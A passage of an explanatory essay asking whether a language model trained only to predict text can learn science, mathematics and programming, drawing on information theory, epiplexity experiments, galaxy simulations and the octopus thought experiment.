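# Can a Text Predictor Learn Science, Mathematics and Programming from Text Alone?

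## The argument and the terms it uses

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. Engineers make one by running a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, on an enormous collection of writing and gradually adjusting those numbers to improve its predictions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all began this way. People now use them to write programs, work through mathematics and answer questions about physics, and researchers disagree about how much of that ability can come from learning to predict text.

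Some critics think text alone can supply very little. In *AI and the limits of language*, an essay of August 2022, Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun argued that no system that learns from words alone will come near human intelligence, "even if trained from now until the heat death of the universe". Browning is a philosopher, and LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was then chief AI scientist at Meta. LeCun was still critical in April 2026, when he told an audience that large language models are not the future of AI, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). The same reasoning applied to science, mathematics and programming gives a narrower claim that is easier to test, because answers in those subjects are usually right or wrong.

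### How a text predictor works

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. At every position it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. Take the words "gravity weakens with the square of the", which a physics text would probably continue with "distance". Early in training a model might give "distance" a probability of 1/8, and later 1/2. The cost of each prediction, in bits, is

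cost = −log₂(probability given to the token that actually came next).

A token that the model gave a probability of 1/8 scores 3 bits, because 2³ = 8, and one it gave 1/2 scores 1 bit. If the model spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, every token would score 16 bits. The average score per token over a long text is the loss, and training adjusts the network's numbers to lower it. (Many papers use natural logarithms and give the loss in nats; one bit is about 0.69 nats.) Some loss always remains because, for example, no predictor can tell which name a novelist will pick for a character. Theorists call this remainder the irreducible entropy of the text.

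The loss formula contains no term for gravity, so the loss on "distance" falls in the same way whether the network has learned a stock phrase or something closer to the law of gravity. Some tokens are easy to predict. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, 2025) points out that a model can learn from simple frequencies that "morning" often follows "Good". The number at the end of a worked physics problem is harder to predict, since the exact problem may never have appeared in the training text. Much of the dispute is about what a network must learn in order to predict tokens of this second kind.

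A language model first learns to predict existing text, a stage called pretraining. Post-training then adds signals that raw text does not contain. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, LeCun describes the main ones: experts write example answers, people rate the model's outputs, and a computer can run or check outputs that are programs or proofs. The phrase "from text alone" therefore applies to a model only before post-training. A finished commercial system has also learned from human judgement and checked answers, and it can often use tools such as a Python interpreter.

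When a finished system solves a hard problem, a critic can credit the raters and proof checkers rather than prediction. Lupyan and colleagues reply that the supervised stage is relatively small and works only on top of a large model already trained by prediction. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, add that pretrained models can pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, with no further training, which makes it hard to attribute everything to the later stage. These are reasons to think that pretraining accounts for much of the system's ability, but only experiments on pretrained models, or on small models trained from scratch, can measure how much.

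### Four tests of higher-level knowledge

The claim also needs a definition of what the text predictor supposedly cannot learn. Higher-level knowledge here means laws, concepts, proofs and procedures that hold for cases outside the training text. A learner can have more or less of it, and four tests of rising difficulty separate the degrees. Newton's law of gravitation will serve for all four. It gives the force between two bodies as

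F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

The easiest test is to ask a model to recall a law. Language models have long done fairly well at recalling well-known results. *Galactica* (2022), a model trained on scientific papers and reference works, scored 68.2% on a test of recalling equations, against 49.0% for GPT-3. Recall is weaker for results outside the textbooks. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked fourteen models to reproduce published formulas from 118 research problems, given only the names of the input and output variables. Eleven of the formulas were reproduced by all fourteen models, and 46 by none.

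Applying a formula is harder than reciting it. Suppose a planet has twice the Earth's mass and circles a star like the Sun at three times the Earth's distance. The star's pull on it is 2/3², or 2/9, of the Sun's pull on the Earth. A learner who can only repeat the formula will not find this answer unless some text contains that exact case. The same Galactica model that recalled two equations in three solved only 20.4% of the problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions. The difference may reflect the gap between reciting and applying, but it is suggestive at most because the two tests cover different material. The scores are also four years old.

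Transfer means applying a law in a field other than the one where the learner met it. Someone who learned about gravitation from the orbits of planets should be able to use it to explain tides. Johannes Kepler's older rule, that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, predicts orbits very well but can't explain tides. Newton's law of gravitation explains both, and Kepler's ellipses follow from it. A learner could therefore predict every orbit correctly while knowing only a rule like Kepler's.

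Discovery is the hardest test for a model and the hardest to design, because every large collection of text already contains Newton's law of gravity. Researchers therefore change the law. *NewtonBench* (2025) has 324 such tasks in 12 areas of physics. In one, gravity weakens with distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2, and the model has to discover this by running simulated experiments. *NewtonBench* reports a clear but fragile ability to do this in eleven models. Changing an exponent adds only modest novelty, however, and *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) objects that such benchmarks give the model the relevant variables, whereas Newton had to work out that mass and distance mattered.

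Huang and colleagues added new terms to published research formulas. They scored each attempt from 0 to 100, where 50 meant recovering only the published formula and 100 meant recovering the whole altered formula. GPT-6 averaged 72 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 59. These scores are evidence against the claim that present AI systems can only recite. They are less direct evidence about text prediction, because every model had been post-trained, wrote and ran its own Python code, and could query a simulator for data.

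### The premises

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Text is low-level relative to the knowledge in question. It consists of many small parts, and laws or proofs appear only in their combination.
2. Text is a lossy record of thought. What the writer left out cannot be recovered from what the writer put down.
3. Prediction rewards surface patterns. A model can lower its loss without acquiring the causes that produced the text.
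4. No feasible amount of data or computing power closes the gap.

Therefore a text predictor cannot learn science, mathematics or programming.

The first premise draws on the fact that scientists often make useful predictions by ignoring detail. LeCun remarks that one could in principle describe a conversation between two people in terms of quantum field theory, but nobody does because the calculation would be hopeless; psychology works at a more useful level. Likewise, the gas law PV = nRT gives the pressure of a gas without the position of every molecule. Critics who compare learning from text to simulating a galaxy from its atoms treat tokens as the equivalent of molecules. LeCun does not go that far. He thinks predicting detail is a serious obstacle for video but "not too much of a problem" for language, where the number of possible words is finite. He and Browning even describe language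 as extremely abstract. Lupyan and colleagues use the same observation to argue for the other side. They point out that few people could invent number words, yet any child who learns a language gets them ready-made, along with thousands of other abstractions. The first premise is therefore somewhat doubtful even before any experiment, since prominent critics of language models reject a good part of it.

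They are much more attached to the second. Browning and LeCun call language a low-bandwidth medium that conveys little unless the reader supplies the background. Human readers know that the pen in "The box was in the pen" is a child's playpen, not a writing tool, because they know the sizes of things. A musical score similarly leaves out most of what one hears in a recording. The same worry underlies the thought experiment of an octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns the messages without ever seeing what they are about.

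The premise claims both that sentences omit knowledge and that this knowledge cannot be recovered from text. The examples support only the first claim, because another sentence may supply what one omits. Browning and LeCun concede this when they explain that language models use the surrounding words to piece together the background. To support the second claim, they would need to identify knowledge that science, mathematics or programming requires and that no text supplies, even indirectly. Their best candidates are practical skills such as surfing, and it is not obvious that a proof leaves out anything comparable.

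The most striking evidence for the third premise is a network that learned to predict planetary positions almost perfectly without learning anything resembling Newton's law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted the next position with an R² (the share of the variation that the predictions account for) above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. The search produced a different nonsensical formula for each sample of solar systems, including one in which the force depended on a single mass and not on distance.

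Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to the design of the experiment. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so at the start of training the network represented neighbouring points as no more alike than distant ones. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates, added noise during training to keep errors from accumulating, and limited the network to the most recent positions. The network then formed an internal representation of Newtonian force. When it could use a long stretch of past positions, it instead fitted ellipses, as Kepler did. The two papers support a moderate form of the third premise: low loss does not guarantee that a network has learned the cause, and small design choices can determine whether it does. They do not support the idea that learning to predict prevents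 a network from learning causes. Both papers trained networks on coordinates, whereas physics prose states the law outright.

The same problem appears on a smaller scale in ordinary language. Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4 whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it answered correctly ten times out of ten. When they wrote "sphere" and "cube" instead, it answered incorrectly eight times out of ten, although the physics was the same. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and this kind of failure is better evidence about that model than about text prediction in general.

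The fourth premise turns the claim that learning from text is difficult into the claim that it is impossible. Gary Marcus's criticism of GPT-2, an early language model, partly took this form. LeCun now argues that there will always be a long tail of questions that nobody has trained the system to answer, and that human-level AI needs new ideas as well as more scale. If text is low-level and prediction only sometimes leads to causes, learning from text may be slow and wasteful, but a larger model with more data might still succeed. Without the fourth premise, only the second could make the conclusion follow, and then only if the missing information is both necessary and impossible to recover.

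### Strong and weak versions

People who make this argument may mean either of two things. In the strong version, learning these subjects from text is impossible in principle, whatever the amount of data and computing power, so a model could train until the heat death of the universe without succeeding. In the weak version, it is possible but too inefficient for any realistic project to achieve.

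A single model that learned from text alone and passed, say, the application test in mathematics would refute the strong version for that test and subject, however much its training cost. It would not refute the weak version, which is a claim about cost. The weak version makes a definite prediction only when its defender names a budget, and it can be true one year and false a few years later.

Arguments about ideal predictors address only the strong version. For example, the forum post *The Limit of Language Models* argues that because human writing includes experiment records, log files and research papers, a model that kept lowering its loss on all of it would eventually have to learn the processes that produced them, and would arrive at general intelligence. The post concedes that a bound which exists in principle may never be reached in practice, so its argument does not refute the weak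 version. It also concedes that the whole written record might fit several possible universes without showing which one is ours, which leaves a slight possibility that the strong version is true.

Neither version of the argument is about consciousness. Browning and LeCun mix that subject with the question of what a system can learn from text. They open with the Google engineer who declared the company's chatbot LaMDA a person, and conclude that language is the wrong kind of knowledge for becoming one. They may be right, but a system that isn't a person might still be able to calculate the height of a tide.

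It is harder to say whether a model "really" understands. Yildirim and Paul distinguish instrumental knowledge, the ability to perform tasks, from worldly knowledge, which rests on an internal model of how things are. The tests of application, transfer and discovery can detect this difference when it affects the answers, as it may have with the sphere and the cube. A difference that affects no answers may still matter to a philosopher, but it has no bearing on whether a text predictor can learn physics in the sense that the four tests define.

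## Is text too low-level? The comparison with simulating a galaxy from atoms

Leaving quantum chance and dark matter aside, the laws that govern atoms, together with the position and motion of every atom at some moment, determine what a galaxy will do next. But nobody could use those laws to predict it, because the stars and gas of the Milky Way contain roughly 10⁶⁸ atoms, and a computer that used even one atom of memory for each would need as many atoms as the galaxy. By analogy, the statistics of tokens may determine mathematics in principle, because a full record of which symbols follow which would make correct proofs more likely than incorrect ones. But a machine that works with tokens might never arrive at a theorem, just as a simulation of individual atoms would never get as far as a spiral arm.

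Put this way, the argument is about the resources needed, so it supports only the weak version of the critics' claim. It also assumes that a learner who starts from low-level data has to keep working at that level, but astronomers don't simulate galaxies atom by atom.

### How astronomers simulate a galaxy

Astronomers simulate galaxies by coarse-graining, or replacing many low-level details with a few variables that still predict what matters. *The nature of the Norma arm as a bar-driven star-forming shock front* (2026), a study of one of the Milky Way's spiral arms, models the whole galaxy with four components: a disc of stars, a central bulge of stars, a halo of dark matter and a disc of gas. The simulation's finest detail is 74 parsecs (about 240 light years) across, and a cube that wide near the Sun would hold tens of thousands of stars. It represents the gas by bulk properties such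 as density and temperature, not by individual molecules.

Many simulations represent stars and gas as particles, each standing for a fixed mass. In *The First Star-by-star N-body/Hydrodynamics Simulation of Our Galaxy*, Hirashima, Harada and colleagues (2025) report that, among simulations that include gas, the most detailed earlier one of a galaxy this size used particles of 400 solar masses. Their simulation uses particles of 0.75 solar masses, so each star particle stands for roughly one star, which is still about 10⁵⁷ atoms. It has 300 billion particles, 72 billion of them for stars, and ran on about seven million processor cores.

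Exploding stars had been the main obstacle. The gas around a supernova is so hot and fast that a simulation has to follow it in steps of about 100 years, while the galaxy changes over hundreds of millions of years. Hirashima and colleagues trained a neural network on separate, detailed simulations of single explosions. When a star is about to explode, the program copies a cube of gas 60 parsecs wide and sends it to the network, which predicts the density, temperature and velocity of the gas 100,000 years later. Meanwhile, the simulation advances the rest of the galaxy in steps of 2,000 years, and after 50 steps the program puts the predicted gas back into the galaxy.

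The team projects that simulating a million years of galactic history would take 2.78 hours with this method and 315 hours without it. RIKEN's *The simulated Milky Way* (2025), the announcement from the Japanese institute where Hirashima works, describes a run of only 10,000 years, or five steps. The shortcut itself has better support. In an earlier test that RIKEN (2025) announced, a galaxy simulated for 200 million years looked very similar with and without the network, and the version with the network ran four times as fast.

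Gravity allows a simulation to omit much of the detail. Every particle pulls on every other, so 300 billion particles would require about 10²³ force calculations at each step. The program instead treats a distant group of particles as a single body, so the number of calculations grows as N log N rather than N², where N is the number of particles. This works because the pull of a distant cluster depends almost entirely on its total mass and position, so swapping two stars inside it changes that pull very little.

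For a single star the saving is greater still. If a star moves in a circle and the mass inside its orbit is spread evenly in all directions, its speed v follows from

v² = GM / r,

where r is the distance to the galactic centre and M is the mass inside the orbit. The Sun is about 27,000 light years out. With M at about 100 billion solar masses, the formula gives a speed of about 230 kilometres per second and one orbit every 220 million years. A less tidy orbit needs six numbers for the star's starting position and velocity and perhaps a dozen more for the shape of the galaxy. These few numbers do the work of 10⁶⁸ atoms, at least for this question. They would be useless for predicting which gas cloud will collapse next.

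### Why a limited predictor might find the higher level

Physicists supplied the variables in all of these simulations. The supernova network received density, temperature and velocity as inputs and did not have to discover them. Nobody supplies such variables to a text predictor, so the galaxy simulations show that useful higher-level variables exist, but not that a network would find them.

A network has a reason to find higher-level patterns, because they can greatly reduce the computation a prediction takes. John Conway's Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of cells, shows this clearly. Each cell is alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Nothing in these rules refers to moving objects, yet a pattern of five live cells called the glider reappears one cell further along the diagonal every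 four steps. Finding where a lone glider will be after 4,000 steps on a 2,000 by 2,000 grid takes 16 billion updates if the rules are applied to every cell. A person who recognises gliders can instead divide 4,000 by 4 to find that it will have moved 1,000 cells along the diagonal.

A predictor with limited computing power can therefore do better with knowledge of gliders than with the rules alone, whereas one with unlimited computing power could just run the rules. Similarly, a text predictor that cannot memorise every equation that might appear would have a lower loss on new problems if it learned a method for solving equations.

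But training may not find the method, because small adjustments can keep lowering the loss for a long time by adding more local tricks. For example, the network that predicted planetary positions almost perfectly did not learn a usable law of force.

### Epiplexity: measuring what a limited learner can extract

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much structure a bounded learner can extract from a dataset. The idea is similar to sending a colleague a large file in the shortest possible message. The message contains a program that predicts the file and the information needed to correct what the program fails to predict. The length of this second part, in bits, is the program's loss added up over the file. A longer program may predict better and so shorten the second part, which creates a trade-off between the two lengths.

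Finzi and colleagues add a time limit T. Among all programs P that run within T, let P* be the one that makes the whole message shortest, on average, for data X:

P* minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits, P(X) is the probability it gives to the data and E is the average over possible data. Then

- epiplexity is S_T(X) = |P*|, the length of the best program;
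- time-bounded entropy is H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], the part that remains unpredictable.

Epiplexity counts structure and time-bounded entropy counts noise. A million coin flips have almost no epiplexity, because a very short program ("give each side probability 1/2") does as well as any, and a million bits of entropy. The sequence 010101… has little of either. Most interesting is the output of a good pseudorandom generator, a procedure that stretches a short secret key into a long string of digits. An observer with unlimited time could try every key, so for that observer a 256-bit key accounts for the whole string. For any observer with realistic limits the string looks like coin flips, with nearly maximal entropy and almost no structure. (The proof assumes that secure generators exist, as most cryptographers believe.)

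The galaxy comparison would be right for the pseudorandom string. If mathematics were hidden in text as the key is hidden in those digits, it would be present, but no learner with a practical amount of compute would find it. We would then expect the loss to stay flat however long training continued.

No one can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simplest estimate is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss averages 1 bit per token above its final value for a billion tokens and then flattens, the network has absorbed about a billion bits. In a stricter method, they train a second network on text that the first one generates and add up the differences between the two networks' predictions. The simple estimate is usually several times larger, but the two methods rank most datasets in a similar order.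 Both estimates depend on the type of network and how well the researchers tuned it.

With this measure Finzi and colleagues address three results of classical information theory that seem to clash with experience.

In information theory, a fixed procedure cannot create information (the data processing inequality is one form of this rule). Yet AlphaZero learned superhuman chess from the rules alone. To study this, Finzi and colleagues used elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, where a cell's next value depends only on itself and its two neighbours. They ran three of the 256 possible rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained transformers to predict the last row from the first. Under rule 15, which produces regular patterns, the loss quickly reached its minimum. Under rule 30, the transformers made no progress. Under rule 54, which produces a mixture of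 order and disorder, the loss kept falling slowly as computing power grew, and the estimated epiplexity (the amount of learnable structure) was far higher than for the other two. All three programs are tiny, so the length of a source's description is a poor guide to how much can be learned from its output.

The second result is that X followed by Y contains the same information as Y followed by X. For a limited learner, though, the two orders can be very different. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is very hard. Finzi and colleagues tested this on a large collection of chess games from the website Lichess, using models with 1 million to 160 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). In one version, each record gave the moves and then the final position, which can be worked out by simply tracking each piece. In the other,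 the position came first, so the model had to predict which moves had led to it.

The position-first games were harder to predict, and the models ended with a higher loss, but their epiplexity was also higher. The difference disappeared at small computing budgets. Finzi and colleagues then trained a 10-million-parameter model of each kind on 50,000 further examples of two new tasks. The two did equally well on difficult chess puzzles, but the position-first model was clearly more accurate at judging which side was ahead and by how much. Both models had received the same extra examples, so this difference must come from the earlier prediction training, in which the model with the worse loss had learned something more useful. Comparing losses across different arrangements of the data is therefore a poor way to judge how much knowledge a model has acquired.

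The third result, that a predictor can at best match the process that produced its data, suggests that it can't learn anything the process did not contain. Finzi and colleagues respond with an experiment on emergence, the appearance of higher-level patterns from simple rules. They ran rule 54 for 64 steps and trained some transformers to predict the final row directly and others to write out every fourth row first. With little computing power, the direct predictors did better, and their epiplexity rose as they received more. Past a certain amount, the step-by-step predictors suddenly overtook them and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because these networks had learned the short rule itself and had enough computing power to apply it. Writing out only two, four or eight rows gave no advantage.

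So a predictor that lacks the computing power for the low-level calculation may have to learn more about the higher level than one that has it. Finzi and colleagues suppose that the direct predictors learned to recognise gliders and their collisions, which rule 54 also produces. This is an inference, because epiplexity measures how much a network has learned but not what it has learned. They make a similar point about natural data. A vast computer might reproduce all of it by simulating basic physics, but no real observer can do this, and for real observers the structure lies in the higher-level patterns.

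Another experiment used the Lorenz equations, a simple system in which tiny differences in the starting point grow until long-range forecasts become impossible. The model had to predict the state so far ahead that the starting point was no help. It could not predict where the system would be, but it learned a reasonable approximation of the butterfly-shaped region where the system spends its time. Climate scientists similarly forecast average rainfall decades ahead without knowing the weather on any particular day.

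None of this guarantees that a text predictor will learn the structure that mathematics needs. Finzi and colleagues warn that a model can learn a lot of structure that is irrelevant to a given task.

### Do words resemble atoms?

The galaxy comparison also assumes that tokens are like atoms, but pixels would be a closer match. Finzi and colleagues compared 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small greyscale images, using about 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Web text had the most epiplexity and the images had the least. More than 99% of the information in the images was noise to the network, such as the exact brightness of a pixel. Most of the information in text was also noise, but the share was smaller.

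The gap appears to persist at larger scale. Finzi and colleagues use published scaling laws to give a formula for the epiplexity that a very large model would eventually reach. For a trillion tokens, their constants give about 90 billion bits for language and 5 billion for 32-by-32-pixel images. If a program first replaces patches of pixels with entries from a learned codebook, the image figure rises to about 14 billion. This coarse-graining seems to leave more for the model to learn, although a trillion codebook entries also cover far more pictures than a trillion pixels.

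Text has usually already condensed low-level detail into higher-level concepts before a model is trained on it. Physicists didn't settle on the modern concept of energy until the nineteenth century, and the word now appears in millions of the sentences a language model is trained on. The word "function" similarly condenses a mathematical concept, and in programming a single name can stand for thousands of lines of code. Writers choose these words for their meaning, whereas atoms aren't arranged to explain the galaxy they make up. A textbook contains the phrase "spiral arm", usually with an explanation nearby.

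The essay *World, mind, and learnability* argues that the text a person writes follows what their brain is doing, but in a space with far fewer dimensions. A full description of a brain's state would take an enormous list of numbers, since a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, each with something like 10,000 connections. If the essay is right, the equivalent of atoms would be the writer's neurons, and text would be closer to the short list of numbers that describes an orbit. The essay does not measure this correspondence, however, and a summary of a brain's activity may well omit things that a reader needs.

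Simulating a system also differs from learning from records of it. An astronomer who simulates a galaxy has to calculate the consequences of low-level laws, whereas a text predictor is given consequences, in the form of finished proofs, working programs and worked examples, and is trained to find regularities in them. Kepler similarly found elliptical orbits in a table of planetary positions, without calculating how the planets' atoms behave.

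Text differs from a galaxy in one way that favours the critics. Small errors about individual stars tend to cancel out, but in mathematics and programming one wrong symbol can change the result. Changing "<" to "≤" can make a program read one item too many, and a misplaced minus sign can ruin a proof. A coarse-grained description that keeps the general drift of a text, as a summary does, would lose these details. Whatever higher-level variables a model uses for algebra must therefore preserve signs and quantities, and knowing roughly what proofs usually look like is not enough. This makes the learning problem harder, and may help explain why models could write fluent mathematical prose before they could reliably get the answer right.

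### Models that read single characters

A model that reads characters or bytes (the 8-bit units in which computers store text) lacks the head start that whole words give. It works at about the lowest level of written language, receiving "energy" as six separate symbols, none of which has anything to do with physics.

In the best-known early example, from 2017, Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever trained a network to predict product reviews one character at a time. They found a single unit, since nicknamed the sentiment neuron, whose value tracked whether a review was favourable, although the network had been trained without sentiment labels. Sentiment is much simpler than a theorem, but it is still higher-level knowledge, because it is a property of the whole review and not of any letter in it.

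In *Unsupervised Natural Question Answering with a Small Model*, Andrews and Witteveen (2019) repeat an explanation from a talk by Sutskever. Basic words and structures affect the loss more than features such as sentiment or the arc of a story, so the higher-level features appear only in models large enough to have captured the basics. As an invented example, suppose that once in every 500 characters a reviewer chooses between "great" and "awful", and that knowing the reviewer's opinion settles the choice. This knowledge saves 1 bit per 500 characters, or 0.002 bits per character. A model that knows nothing and spreads its probability evenly over 96 symbols has a loss of about 6.6 bits per character, and learning to spell removes a large part of that. If spelling saves even half of it, the incentive to learn about opinions still exists but is more than a thousand times weaker than the incentive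 to learn spelling, so a small network will use its capacity on spelling. The incentive to learn a rarely used theorem must be weaker still.

The web-text and chess models in the epiplexity study also read single characters. The chess model received a knight's move as the letter N followed by a letter and a digit, and the board only as a line of symbols recording where the pieces stood. Predicting those symbols still taught it something that later helped it judge positions. The web-text result counts just as much against the galaxy comparison, because text had more learnable structure than images even when split into single characters. The models were small by current standards, and neither experiment tested mathematics or programming.

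Reading characters takes more computation than reading tokens. A token of ordinary English averages about four characters, so the same passage becomes about four times as long. In a standard transformer, which compares each position with all the earlier ones, the number of comparisons goes up about sixteenfold. That is a good reason to use tokens, but the increase is far smaller than the gap between what a computer can do and what simulating 10⁶⁸ atoms would require.

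## Is text too lossy? What information theory rules out

One sentence about a thunderstorm leaves out almost everything that happened, and no reader can work out the rest from that sentence. The critics' second premise extends this to writing in general. They argue that text is a lossy record of thought, so a model trained on text can never recover what the writers left out. Information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another, partly supports them, because it sets a limit on what any model can learn from text. But that limit depends on what the whole collection of text contains, and single sentences are a poor guide to that.

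### What the data processing inequality forbids

The argument pictures a chain with four stages:

world → thought → text → model.

People observe the world and form beliefs about it, they write some of those beliefs down, and engineers train a model on the writing. Call the four stages W, T, X and M. The mutual information between the world and the text is

I(W; X) = H(W) − H(W | X),

where H(W) is a person's uncertainty about the world in bits, and H(W | X) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the text. If each stage depends on the earlier ones only through the stage just before it, then

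I(W; M) ≤ I(W; X) ≤ I(W; T).

This is the data processing inequality. The proof takes one line, because there are two ways to add up what the text and the model together reveal about the world:

I(W; X) + I(W; M | X) = I(W; M) + I(W; X | M).

The term I(W; M | X) is the information about W that the model adds for someone who already has the text. It is zero because the model has no other source of information about W. The last term, I(W; X | M), cannot be negative, so I(W; M) cannot exceed I(W; X).

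Suppose W is the answer to a yes/no question, with both answers equally likely at first, so that the uncertainty is 1 bit. A witness forms the right belief 70% of the time and writes it down as intended 75% of the time. The document is right when both steps succeed or both fail, which has probability 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.6. A report that is right with probability p carries

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

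bits. The witness's belief therefore carries about 0.12 bits and the document only about 0.03. No way of reading that document, however clever, will recover the difference.

The inequality holds for a model of any size. A model that learns only from text cannot know how a coin landed if nobody recorded the result and the result affected nothing that anyone did record. The critics are right about such cases, and more computing power will not help.

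But X stands for the entire collection of text, and T for the thoughts of everyone who contributed to it, so the inequality allows a model to learn more than any one author knew. Some text also doesn't pass through human thought. An automatic weather station's log, for example, may contain a pattern that no meteorologist has noticed. In that case the text can hold more information about the world than its authors' thoughts did, and only the first half of the inequality still applies.

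A mathematical theorem follows from its axioms, so in Shannon's sense it adds no information to them, even if the proof took three centuries to find. The usual axioms of set theory fit on a page or two, and nearly all of ordinary mathematics follows from them. The difficulty for a text predictor learning mathematics is therefore computation, which mutual information leaves out and epiplexity is meant to include, rather than a shortage of information. The rules of a programming language are human conventions, but its designers usually publish them. Physics depends more on the written record, because nobody can deduce the strength of gravity from axioms, so someone has to measure it and write it down.

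The inequality also assumes that the model learns about the world only through text. When post-training rewards a model for programs that run correctly, the computer that runs them supplies new information, so a limit calculated from the original text no longer applies to the finished system.

### How weak records add up

Now suppose that 101 witnesses write separate documents about the same yes/no question. Each document is right with probability 0.6, and the errors are independent. A reader who goes with the majority is right about 65% of the time with three documents, 75% with eleven and 98% with all 101. The majority verdict of the 101 carries about 0.86 bits, roughly seven times as much as any single witness's belief, even though each document is as lossy as before.

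The gain depends on the documents being independent. If 100 of them copy the remaining one, the majority is right only 60% of the time, the same as a single document. If they derive in nearly equal numbers from five independent originals, it is right about 68% of the time. Many web pages repeat one another, so the number of pages that contain a claim greatly overstates the evidence for it.

Errors can also lean in one direction. If a misconception is so common that each document is right with probability only 0.4, the majority of 101 documents is wrong about 98% of the time. A learner who sees 61 documents give the answer "yes" and 40 give "no" can't tell from the count alone whether the writers are fairly reliable and the answer is yes, or the writers share a misconception and the answer is no. More documents of the same kind wouldn't help the learner decide between these explanations.

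Other kinds of evidence can separate them, such as how accurately the same writers answered questions whose answers the learner already knows. In mathematics and the exact sciences, answers also constrain one another. Someone who reads that 7 × 8 = 54 can find the mistake by comparing it with 7 × 4 = 28 and 28 × 2 = 56, without knowing anything about who made it. But a false date in a minor poet's biography may not contradict anything else in print.

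### The CT-scan objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, described GPT-4's task as modelling "the thoughts in your mind whose shadow is your text output". Connor Blake, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, responded by asking how anyone knows that the shadow contains enough to reconstruct the thoughts. He compared the problem to medical imaging. A CT scanner computes the inside of a body from X-ray projections, which may or may not be enough to determine what is there. Blake pointed out that a scan can find a tumour but can't show which gene mutated.

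A grid of two rows and two columns, with a 0 or a 1 in each cell, is enough to see when this objection succeeds. Suppose a scanner reports only the sum of each row and each column, and consider two patterns:

| Pattern | Top row | Bottom row | Row sums | Column sums | Sum from top left to bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 0 | 0 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| B | 0 1 | 1 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |

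Grids A and B have the same row and column sums, so a million repeated scans from those two directions would not distinguish them. Row and column sums identify 14 of the 16 possible grids and confuse only A with B, so adding a single sum along the diagonal makes all 16 distinguishable.

Statisticians call this property identifiability. A hidden cause is identifiable from some kind of data if no other cause would have produced the same data. The grid is identifiable from several measurements together, even though none of them comes close to determining it alone. This depends on whether the measurements differ in the right way, which can't be determined from how much detail each one loses.

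Blake is right that no X-ray, from any angle, will show a genetic mutation. To find it, a hospital would use a different kind of measurement, a laboratory test on a piece of the tumour. The written record likewise includes laboratory reports and DNA sequences as well as descriptions of scans. To prove from Blake's analogy that science cannot be learned from text, a critic would have to name two rival theories that fit everything anyone has written, including the experimental records, but differ in a way that matters to science.

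Reconstructing a writer's thoughts is also different from learning the writer's subject. One physicist may picture gravity as a stretched sheet and another may think only in equations, and both may write F = G m₁m₂ / r². The thought is not identifiable from the formula, but the law is. Yudkowsky's description concerns the writer's thought, whereas the critics draw a conclusion about science, mathematics and programming, where the thing to be learned is the law.

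Blake also doubts that a model trained on the writing of fallible people could discover anything new in an exact subject. The 101 witnesses are a partial answer, since independent mistakes cancel and the combined record can be more accurate than any one contributor. But a mistake that everyone shares will survive unless it conflicts with something else in the record.

### The octopus and the Java programs

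The best-known argument that some knowledge is missing from all text, however much there is, comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They distinguish form, the marks or sounds anyone can observe, from meaning, which they define as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to express. These intents concern something outside language, such as a window the speaker wants open. They conclude that a language model cannot learn meaning because it receives only form. If they are right, language models are "constitutively unable to grasp the meaning of language", as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) puts their conclusion, and more training would not change that.

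In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages by undersea telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can't build one because it doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but it gets by with "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said in similar conversations. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks for help making a weapon, and the octopus can't give any useful advice.

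Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" GPT-2 was large for its time but is tiny by current standards, and chatbots now give sensible advice about bears. This improvement does not directly refute their argument, because companies post-train these chatbots and have trained many of them on images too.

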